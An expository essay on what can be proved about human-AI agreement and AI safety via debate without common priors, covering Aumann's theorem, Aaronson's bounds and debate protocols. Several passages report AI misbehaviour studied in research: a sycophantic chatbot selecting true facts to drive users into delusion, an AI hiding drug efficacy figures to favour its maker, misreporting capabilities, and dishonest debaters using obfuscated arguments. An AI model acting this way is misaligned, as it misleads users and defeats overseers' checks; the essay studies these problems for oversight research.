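# Debate and cooperative games between humans and AI without shared values or a common prior: what can be proved

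## The question, and what a general guarantee would have to say

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want them to. One mathematical branch of it studies conversations in which a person has a decision to make, an AI has relevant information, and the two exchange messages before anyone acts. Theorems in this branch give conditions under which the exchange ends well for the person. The two best-known models are debate and assistance games, and researchers have proved most of their results about them by assuming that the parties already have a good deal in common.

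A doctor and a diagnostic AI assessing a patient with a cough have different evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes such a pair, in which the model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, while the doctor can observe how this patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as input. They may also start from different beliefs. Suppose the doctor works in a district with a lot of tuberculosis and puts the chance of it at one in ten before any test, while the AI, trained on national records, puts it at one in a hundred. A test comes back positive, and both know that a positive result is nine times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without. The doctor's estimate rises to one half, but the AI's rises only to one in twelve, even though both have the same evidence about the patient and neither has made a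 mistake. Their goals may also differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) imagines medical models that prefer better treatments, other things being equal, but also prefer the drugs of the company that built or sponsored them.

### Two models of getting help from an AI that knows more

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Each AI answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge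 follows just this one line of argument, which skilled opponents have picked out as the one that matters, and never has to survey all the destinations. The rules do not require either debater to care about the judge's holiday. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

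*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies assistance games, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Many papers call these games CIRL, after the title. The robot knows how probable each possibility was at the outset, and the human knows that too. In the paper's example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either fifty of each kind or ninety of one. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, and ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if its estimate of θ is above 5/9, and only staples if it is below 4/9. The human's two items add little reward, but the robot can learn about θ from them. Because both players receive the same reward, the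 human has a reason to choose items that teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn from that choice.

### The question

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the two models side by side in a November 2025 lecture, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Nayebi asked whether anything can be proved about such interactions in general "without having to always assume exact alignment or common priors", that is, without assuming that the human and the AI have the same goal or started from the same beliefs. Nayebi (2026) repeated the question the following June in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, at the *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026), which marked fifty years of Robert Aumann's theorem on when rational people can disagree.

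In the conference paper behind the talks, Nayebi argues that debate depends on a correct and unbiased judge, and that assistance games tacitly assume a common prior. Recent work has mostly kept the common prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives both players the initial distribution over states and goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes two cooperative agents with a common objective and unequal information. Nayebi's theorems drop the common prior and show that fully rational parties can still bring their estimates close together, though this takes extra messages. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds formal guarantees stronger for learning people's preferences than for social interaction or long-term change.

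It is easier to prove some result than one that holds in general, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as a success and which cases the guarantee has to cover. Specifying these requires some vocabulary.

### Beliefs, aims and equilibria

A *state* is one way the world might be, described in as much detail as the problem needs. In a diagnosis, the two states might be that the patient has tuberculosis and that the patient does not. A party's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the states before it sees its own evidence. *Evidence* is whatever lets a party tell some states from others. Theorists often represent it as a *knowledge partition*, a division of the states into groups whose members the party cannot tell apart. A doctor who can feel a swollen gland but has no scan can only separate the states with swelling from those without. A rational party updates by Bayes's rule,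 multiplying the prior odds of two states by how many times likelier the evidence is in the first than in the second. This is how odds of 1 to 9 became even odds in the example above, and odds of 1 to 99 became 1 to 11.

Two parties have a *common prior* if they could have reached their present beliefs by starting from the same prior and each updating on its own evidence. People who disagree only because they have seen different evidence still have a common prior. The doctor and the AI in the tuberculosis example don't have a common prior.

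A *utility function* assigns a number to each combination of action and state, and a party prefers whatever makes the expected number larger. Describing an AI this way need not imply that it has an inner life. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, allow that "AI preferences" may be just shorthand for coherent choices.

Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If an AI emails its estimate to two doctors separately, both know the estimate, but neither knows that the other does. If the doctors stand together in front of a screen that shows the estimate, it is common knowledge between them. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976, reprinted 2025) proves Aumann's theorem, that people with the same prior must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. A theorem can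 assume that estimates are common knowledge without assuming a common prior.

A *strategy* is a rule for what to say or do in every situation that may arise. A set of strategies, one for each party, is an *equilibrium* if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game can have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

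### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose the doctor and the AI talk until their estimates match. They now agree, but agreement doesn't guarantee three other things one might want: that the shared estimate is correct, that the AI is honest (it reports what it believes), and that the doctor ends up well off (the action finally taken serves the doctor's own aims).

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give an example of agreement without truth. In a medical version, a doctor's examination and an AI's scan each independently come out positive or negative with equal probability, and the patient has the disease exactly when the two results differ. A party that sees only its own result must estimate the chance of disease at 50%. The two therefore agree from the start, and they learn nothing by exchanging estimates, since each would have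 announced 50% whatever its result. If they had exchanged their results instead, they would have known the answer. The squared gap between their estimates is zero, but the squared distance from either estimate to the answer that the pooled evidence supports is 1/4, the same as for someone with no evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus, and it arises even though both parties are honest throughout. In this literature, "truth" usually means the estimate that the pooled evidence supports, which may still be wrong about a particular patient.

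Agreement without honesty is more familiar. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chatbot that answers with whatever claim, true or false, best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. The user and the bot agree at every turn. The simulated user follows Bayes's rule exactly but takes the bot to be impartial. All users started at even odds between the true and false hypotheses. When the bot behaved this way in every round, half of them became at least 99% confident of the false hypothesis within a hundred rounds.

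Restricting the bot to true statements made such delusions rarer but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which facts to report. In each round it sees two facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5. If the user voices the false opinion, the bot replies with a true fact that supports it unless both facts point the other way, which happens with probability 9/25. The bot therefore gives a misleading reply 64% of the time, compared with 40% if it picked a fact at random. A user who doesn't know the bot is selecting facts moves from 50% to 60% confidence in the falsehood after such a reply, and becomes more likely to voice it again. Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who suspects the bot of sycophancy and reasons correctly about it, which again made delusions rarer but did not eliminate them. A human can therefore reach agreement with a bot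 that never states a falsehood and still end up badly off.

Even when the human and the AI agree on the truth, the human can end up badly off if their agreement leaves out facts that matter to the decision. Suppose the doctor and the AI correctly conclude that the patient has a bacterial infection. Two drugs treat it. The AI's maker sells one that cures 60% of patients, a rival sells one that cures 80%, and only the AI knows these figures. If the AI doesn't mention them and the doctor prescribes the maker's drug because it is the more familiar brand, the patient's chance of recovery is 20 percentage points lower than it could have been, even though the diagnosis was right and nobody lied.

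A human and an AI can also disagree widely and still choose the same action. If an antibiotic is the best choice whenever an infection is more likely than not, a doctor who puts the probability of infection at 60% and an AI that puts it at 95% would both prescribe it. In their paper on competing AIs, Collina and colleagues therefore measure success by the human's utility, not by the distance between beliefs. Nayebi's criterion is agreement, meaning that the parties' expectations must be within a set distance of each other with high probability. Nayebi's paper lists strategic misreporting among the complications that would make the problem harder than its best case, so it assumes honesty. If an AI acts as well as talks, honest reports are not enough. Bergemann and colleagues require both honesty and obedience, because an AI might misreport what it can do in order to get instructions that it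 then finds profitable to ignore.

### What a guarantee ranges over

The theorems to compare have roughly this shape:

> For every combination of priors in some class, every AI goal in some class, and every choice of strategies in some class, the interaction ends in an outcome at least this good.

A guarantee is more general the wider its classes are, but they cannot be unlimited. Suppose a single AI can see a coin that the human cannot. The human scores by guessing the side correctly, and the AI scores when the guess is wrong. If the AI sends the same message whichever side is up, the human will be right half the time. In equilibrium the AI does at least as well as that, so the human is right at most half the time and gains nothing from talking. Priors must be limited too, because by Bayes's rule a doctor who gives tuberculosis a probability of zero will still give it zero after any amount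 of evidence. Bergemann and colleagues let the designer and the AI disagree about how likely each state is, but assume that they agree on which states are possible.

It also matters whether one protocol has to work for the whole class of goals or whether the human can choose a protocol to suit the AI. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies AIs that take turns answering a question with two possible answers, each mainly wanting the human to pick its own answer. If the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the AIs slightly prefer the human to be wrong, then in equilibrium an even number of AIs all give the right answer and an odd number all give the wrong one. If the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the AIs slightly prefer the human to be right, the results are reversed. A human who knows which case holds can choose a safe number of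 debaters, but no number is safe in both cases. The model is tiny, but it shows that proving a safe protocol exists for each known goal may not give a protocol that is safe when the goal is unknown.

The weakest results about strategies concern the best that the parties could do together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that their optimal pair of strategies assumes perfect coordination in advance, which a real robot and its user may not manage. Results on agreement typically assume that everyone reports sincerely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a higher standard for debate, under which a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering AI to be correct on almost all questions. Covering every equilibrium is important because a guarantee about only some of them is of little use if the parties end up in another.

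A guarantee must also specify which of the four outcomes it concerns and what that outcome is compared with. Collina and colleagues compare the human's utility with what a perfectly aligned AI would have provided. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, compare it with what the human would get from the prior alone, and they give an upper bound. If the AI's objective is to have the human guess "1" as often as possible, its information can raise the human's score by at most half.

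Many guarantees hold only "with high probability", and parties with different priors may disagree about that probability. Suppose a protocol fails exactly when the patient has tuberculosis, which has a probability of 1% under the AI's prior and 10% under the doctor's. A guarantee of 95% success is then true under the AI's prior but false under the doctor's, so without a common prior the theorem has to specify whose probabilities it uses.

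## Why a common prior forces agreement, and what happens without one

The proof of Aumann's theorem is short and uses the common prior only in its last step. Suppose a doctor and an AI have the same prior p over a finite set of states, and let A be an event, such as the patient having tuberculosis. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that the doctor's estimate of A is q₁ and the AI's is q₂. Then there is a set of states C such that it is common knowledge that the true state lies in C, and the estimates are q₁ and q₂ everywhere in C. C consists of whole groups of the doctor's partition, since a group partly inside C and partly outside it would leave the doctor unsure whether the true state was in C. For the same reason, C also consists of whole groups of the AI's partition.

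In each of the doctor's groups G within C, the estimate is q₁, so p(A ∩ G) = q₁ p(G). Adding these equations over all the groups gives p(A ∩ C) = q₁ p(C), so q₁ is the probability of A given C. Adding over the AI's groups shows that q₂ is also the probability of A given C, so q₁ = q₂. Aumann published the argument "with some diffidence" because he thought it was so simple.

If the doctor has prior p₁ and the AI has prior p₂, every step before the last still holds. The doctor's estimate is then p₁(A | C) and the AI's is p₂(A | C). When these estimates are common knowledge, any gap between them comes entirely from the priors, because C contains only public information.

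### A conversation over four states

Two parties with a common prior can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, which we can apply to a human and an AI. The human can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. The AI can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. Suppose the true state is 1 and both estimate the probability of the event {1, 4}. The human's estimate is 1/2 and the AI's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But the AI cannot exclude state 3, in which the human would not know whether the AI's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem does not apply yet.

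The two can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different estimate (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023, *Rational Dialogues*).

| Turn | Speaker | Estimate in states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Announcement in state 1 | State newly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | none |
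| 2 | AI | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 3 | Human | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 4 | AI | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2 | none |

The human announces 1/2 twice, but the AI learns something only the second time. On turn 1 the human would have said 1/2 in every state. By turn 3 the human knows that the state is not 4, and so would have said 0 in state 3. The AI can now rule out state 3, and its estimate rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

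Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Each announcement either rules out some state or teaches the listener nothing, so the parties can learn from only finitely many announcements. Once neither can learn more from the other, their estimates are common knowledge and must be equal.

Two people who start with the same estimate can still change it by sharing their estimates. A LessWrong forum review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. If both see heads, both put the chance of a heads bias at 90%. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin learns that she saw heads too. She may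 have seen the same flip, which would add no evidence, or the other one, which would add a lot, so his estimate rises to about 94%. She then moves to 94% as well. If they had described what they saw instead, they would have ended at 90% if it was the same flip and 99% if it wasn't.

The review also shows that a small change in the probabilities can break a false consensus, like the doctor and the AI's agreement on 50%. If two people each roll a fair die in private, both will put the chance that their numbers match at 1/6 forever. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that each face has a different probability between 16.4% and 17%, each person's estimate depends on the number rolled, and announcing the estimate reveals the number. The 1982 paper shows that cases like the fair dice are rare in this sense. But breaking the consensus this way requires people to announce their estimates to a tenth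 of a percentage point and to draw conclusions from the last digit.

### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two parties with a common prior can approximately agree after a number of messages that does not depend on how many states of the world are possible. Suppose they take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4 therefore takes at most 64 messages, whether the subject is a coin toss or the climate, and agreement within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes at most 1,000. Aaronson had expected to find that honest people disagree because such conversations, though certain to end, can take too long.

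The proof works because the estimate moves like a random walk while the two disagree. At each step it goes up or down by about ε, with no tendency in either direction, and it always stays between 0 and 1. Such a walk reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps.

To make this exact, Aaronson tracks the average of the squared estimate over all states, weighted by the common prior. Consider all the states in which the speaker announces some number x. The listener now knows x and also has private evidence, so the listener's estimate varies across these states. These estimates must still average x, because dividing a set of states into smaller groups does not change the average over the set. The listener's average squared estimate therefore exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between them. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square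 by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

In the four-state example, the human's estimate on turn 1 is 1/2 in every state, so its average square is 1/4. The average square is 1/3 for the AI's estimate on turn 2, 3/8 for the human's on turn 3, and 3/8 for the AI's on turn 4. The first increase, 1/12, equals the average squared gap between the human's first estimate and the AI's reply. The last increase is zero because the two now agree in every state.

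The parties can also exchange two-bit messages instead of precise numbers. In this version of the protocol, each compares their estimate with that of an imaginary onlooker who shares their prior and hears the conversation but has no private evidence, then announces only "high", "low" or "medium". The bound is the same up to a constant factor, although the constant in the proof is large (3,072) and Aaronson did not try to reduce it.

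The averaging step shows how strong an assumption the common prior is. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice hears this and says 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, which few people expect when they enter an argument. His estimate might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should not expect it to be halfway between 5% and 90%.

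The bound has limits even when the parties share a prior. The probability 1 − δ is measured under that prior, so if the prior is wrong about the world, the conversation may take much longer in the states that actually occur. The parties must also be able to do the calculations. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is not practical. Collina and colleagues get the same 1/(δε²) rate from calibration, a much weaker requirement than ideal reasoning from a common prior.

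The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof also requires the parties to have common knowledge of which prior they share and that both update on it by Bayes's rule. Lederman constructs examples in which people have a common prior and update correctly, but still disagree publicly because some of this is not common knowledge. Even if a developer gave an AI exactly its user's prior, that would not guarantee agreement, because the user would also have to know that the AI had it.

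### Two people who never move

Suppose two people are discussing whether a sealed box contains a red ball, and neither has any evidence. One assigns this a prior probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. They tell each other these numbers sincerely, and both know that they are sincere. Neither changes their probability, because each would have announced the same number whatever was in the box, so the listener learns nothing about the box from hearing it. More rounds of discussion or more decimal places would not help. In terms of the proof above, C is the set of all states, and the gap of 0.8 is the gap between the priors.

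They would both be happy to bet, though. If the first pays the second a dollar when there is no red ball and receives a dollar when there is one, each expects to gain 80 cents. Samet and others proved that, with finitely many states, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which every party expects to gain in every state. Ziv Hellman argues in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that models without a common prior are still constrained.

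Someone reading a transcript of the conversation could not tell that the common prior was missing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of alternating estimates could begin a conversation between two ideal reasoners with a common prior, as long as no claim of certainty is followed by disagreement. In one of their examples, two people say 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. In another, the estimates run 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 before settling at 3/4. The same method gives a common prior under which two people say 0.9 and 0.1 to each other a hundred times and then agree. Every repetition in that conversation rules something out, whereas none does in the case of the box. A user who has argued with an AI for an hour without either changing their estimate cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the repetitions are ruling anything out.

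### Is a common prior a demand of reason?

If rationality required a common prior, the two people with the box would be making a mistake, and the theorem would cover everyone who was rational. The game theorist John Harsanyi held roughly this view. As Aumann reports it, people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference must come from different information. The disagreement between the doctor and the AI about tuberculosis lends this view some support. The doctor had learned how common the disease was in the district, and if the AI learned it too, its estimate ought to rise. Their apparent difference in priors would then be a difference in evidence. It is much less clear that every difference in priors can be explained this way.

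In 1976 Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's assumption of a common prior, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He did not think this conclusive, because each might suspect the other of systematic bias. In 1987 he relied on the assumption to prove that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is the best response given a signal that may be related to the other players' signals. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Cyril Hédoin, 2016) describes this proof. Aumann presented the result as a consequence of Bayesian rationality, but it follows only if Bayesian rationality includes the common prior.

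A draft of Aumann's 1987 paper argued for assuming a common prior, and Gilboa (1992), in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*, records why Aumann removed the argument. It imagines each person before birth as an "empty shell", able to reason but ignorant even of its own genes. Since nothing distinguishes the shells, the argument goes, they must all have the same prior, and any later differences in their beliefs must come from information. Aumann himself found the flaw, which is that two shells can accept all the same sentences and still disagree about the world. If both accept "I am more likely to become player 1 than the other shell is", their beliefs contradict each other, because "I" refers to a different shell in each case. Gilboa adds that a shell with no idea which shell it is could never find out, since a message such as "the shell by the window is David" helps only a shell that already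 knows whether it is by the window.

Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let utilities differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision maker. Morris also argued that common priors would make public disagreement impossible, although apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Lederman's examples weaken the second argument, because they show that common priors rule out public disagreement only given further assumptions about common knowledge. The first argument is harder to answer. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, replies that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that one cares little about it, so we are not free to vary probabilities in the same way as utilities. That seems right, but it shows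 only that probabilities might be subject to a constraint that doesn't apply to utilities, without identifying that constraint.

Faruk Gul raised a different objection to the assumption in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted 2023). If there was a time before anyone had evidence, Gul saw no reason why people's beliefs should have been equal then. If there was not, people have only their present beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a notational device, so it makes no sense to ask whether people share it. Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier time can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, Aumann derived a common prior by assuming that people with the same information have the same probabilities and that everyone updates by Bayes's rule. Hédoin objects that the first assumption just restates the common prior, which is hard to deny. Aumann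 also wrote that there was "no evidence or even argument that such a situation is tenable", referring to differences in priors that are common knowledge. Hédoin offers sports betting markets as a counterexample.

The criterion about bets does support part of Aumann's position. Whether there is a bet that everyone would always accept depends only on present beliefs, so the common prior assumption is meaningful even if no prior stage ever existed. But the assumption may be true or false of a given pair of agents, and the criterion gives no reason why rationality should make it true.

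Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives an argument that doesn't assume its conclusion, based on where people's priors came from. Suppose Ann and her brother Ben differ about some event because of a gene for optimism: Ann's prior is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. Ann can imagine herself before conception, not yet knowing which gene she will get. Hanson calls her probabilities at that point a *pre-prior*, and requires that it put the event at 0.9 given that she gets the optimist's gene and at 0.1 given that she gets the pessimist's, since that is what she would believe in each case. But if she thinks that which gene she gets has nothing to do with the event, the two conditional probabilities must be equal. They aren't, so she must either adopt a different prior or believe that she was more likely to inherit optimism in a world where optimism was warranted, and that Ben's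 inheritance was not connected with the truth in the same way.

Two people with different priors must therefore disagree about how those priors arose, each believing that their own came from a process better connected to the truth. Hanson thinks that what we know about genetics and upbringing gives nobody much reason to believe this. Aaronson admits that the question is uncomfortable but doesn't accept the conclusion. A person can work out what they would believe with someone else's prior without adopting that belief, and in his view, different priors are a large part of what makes Alice and Bob different people. He calls the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided" as an account of why people disagree, and gives the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school, who are not updating a shared prior over religions.

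I find it hard to see how Hanson's requirement could be met by fiat.

 

The symmetry between Ann and Ben does not hold for a human and an AI, because their priors did not come from the same lottery. The doctor's prior came from genes, schooling and practice, and the AI's from its training data and its developer's choices. Either may have good reason to think that one of these processes produces more accurate priors about tuberculosis than the other. Hanson's condition then allows their priors to differ, but part of their disagreement becomes a question about the two processes' track records, on which both can gather evidence.

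### Does shared evidence remove the difference?

The parties' different priors may not matter if they go on to see enough of the same evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and the two people give the 75% coin prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. They watch the same flips. Each head multiplies both people's odds on the 75% coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. After fifteen heads and five tails, both people's odds have been multiplied by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The first person's odds have gone from 9 to 1 to about 531,000 to 1, and the second person's from 1 to 9 to 6,561 to 1. The first person's odds are still 81 times the second's, but both probabilities are now above 99.98%.

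David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose that whenever the first of two people gives an event positive probability, the second does too. Then the first person gives probability 1 to their forecasts of all future events converging on each other as they watch the same data. If the condition holds in both directions, both people give this probability 1. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, but it requires no common prior and no conversation.

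The condition requires each person to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability for the other, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence of flips. It fails if only one person gives the 75% coin a probability of zero. It also fails if one is certain that the coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other is certain that it is 70%. Both give every finite sequence of flips a positive probability, but the event that the long-run proportion of heads is 75% has probability 1 for one of them and 0 for the other. Their forecasts of the next flip will always differ by five percentage points.

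Even when the condition holds, it guarantees agreement only about what the parties will eventually observe. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, 2016) studies people who watch the same signals and are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the question they care about. Suppose a doctor and an AI want to know whether a drug works, and both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. They see a series of reports, each favourable or unfavourable. The doctor is 97% sure that reports are right 70% of the time, and gives a 1% chance to each of three other accuracy rates: 60%, 40% and 30%. The AI is 97% sure that reports are right 60% of the time, and gives a 1% chance each to 70%, 40% and 30%.

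Suppose that in the long run 70% of the reports are favourable. Either the drug works and the reports are right 70% of the time, or it doesn't work and they are right only 30% of the time. The doctor finds the first explanation 97 times as likely as the second, and ends up 99% sure that the drug works. The AI initially gave 70% and 30% reliability a 1% chance each, so it finds the explanations equally likely and stays at 50%. The two agree that the next report has a 70% chance of being favourable, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they still disagree about whether the drug works, and no further report will change that.

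Reducing the doubt does not reduce the disagreement. If the doctor and the AI each replace the 1% chances with one in a million, the doctor becomes even surer and the AI stays at 50%. But if they had no doubt at all, with the doctor certain of 70% and the AI certain of 60%, both would conclude from the same reports that the drug works. Both also expect to disagree. Before seeing the reports, the doctor is 97% sure that they will settle the question for the doctor and leave the AI's view unchanged, and the AI is 97% sure of the same with the roles reversed.

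Whether the two agree depends on how much less likely they consider large surprises than small ones. The AI in the example expects reports to be right 60% of the time, yet it considers 30% as likely as 70%, which is much closer to 60%. If it gave 70% a chance of one in a hundred and 30% a chance of one in ten thousand, it would end up 99% sure that the drug works, in agreement with the doctor. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the same condition matters in general. When large errors about the signals are vastly less likely than small ones, as with a normal distribution, agreement returns as the doubt vanishes. With heavier-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto, substantial disagreement can survive however small the doubt becomes. Observing directly whether the drug works would also end the dispute, since the drug's effect would then be among the things the two are forecasting. A doctor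 and an AI that forecast tomorrow's temperature on the ward get such feedback every day, but they may never get it on whether a treatment caused a recovery.

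## What the theorems about debate assume

A debate only has to end in the right verdict, even if the participants' beliefs never converge. The theorems about debate show that a debater arguing for the right answer can win whatever the opponent does. Such a result needs no common prior, and most of the proofs contain no prior at all. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) classifies debate as a special case of agreement in which two parties must match exactly, "without any assumption of common priors".

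The debaters don't need to share the judge's values either, as the holiday example showed. They only have to predict the judge's verdicts and try to win. The theorems rest on other assumptions, which researchers have revised as they found some to be unrealistic.

### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice, the AI defending an answer, makes one statement x, and Bob, the AI disputing it, replies with y, then Alice can win exactly when there is an x such that H accepts for every y. With more turns, she can win exactly when there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, such that H accepts.

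Every problem in the class PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of turns, by a standard theorem of complexity theory. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So every such problem has a judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer, which completes the proof. If Alice had no opponent, the same judge could handle only problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof.

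Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. At each turn she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Disputed range | Alice's total | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
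| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that the halves add up and that 15 is not prime. Wherever Alice put the extra prime, Bob would have a false half to choose, because two true counts cannot add up to a false total. For the primes below a billion, the debate would take about thirty turns. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

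*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

The example works whatever anyone believed at the start, but Bob must know which half is false, and with large numbers that could mean counting an enormous number of primes. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

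### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and kept changing the rules to block dishonest tactics such as evasion and ambiguity. They found no fix for one tactic, which they call the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can often break the argument for a false answer into many steps so that both debaters know some step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

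The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number designed to be hard to factor. Fast tests can show that such a number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, pick some number X, and argue that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but reliably picking the false one would amount to factoring the number. Whichever range the debate moves to, the dishonest debater splits it again, and the statement that finally reaches the judge will almost certainly be true.

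The reverse can also happen, when an honest debater with a long proof faces an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake but cannot point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. If an argument has ten thousand steps and one flaw, checking a hundred steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that require factoring. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those had no similar feature to warn the judge. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have proved by writing out the whole argument for a checker. They noted one exception, that random checks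 are enough if an argument "is robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". The later protocols turn this robustness requirement into a mathematical condition.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is.

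The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any small question without showing how it reached the answer. The debaters can also consult this oracle, which amounts to assuming that the AIs have learned to predict people's answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the AIs. The proofs therefore assume that the debaters and the judge share knowledge of how the judge would answer.

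People do not always give the same answer, so one version of the protocol lets the oracle answer yes with some probability. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and states that three quarters of raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, a sample of raters looks at the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

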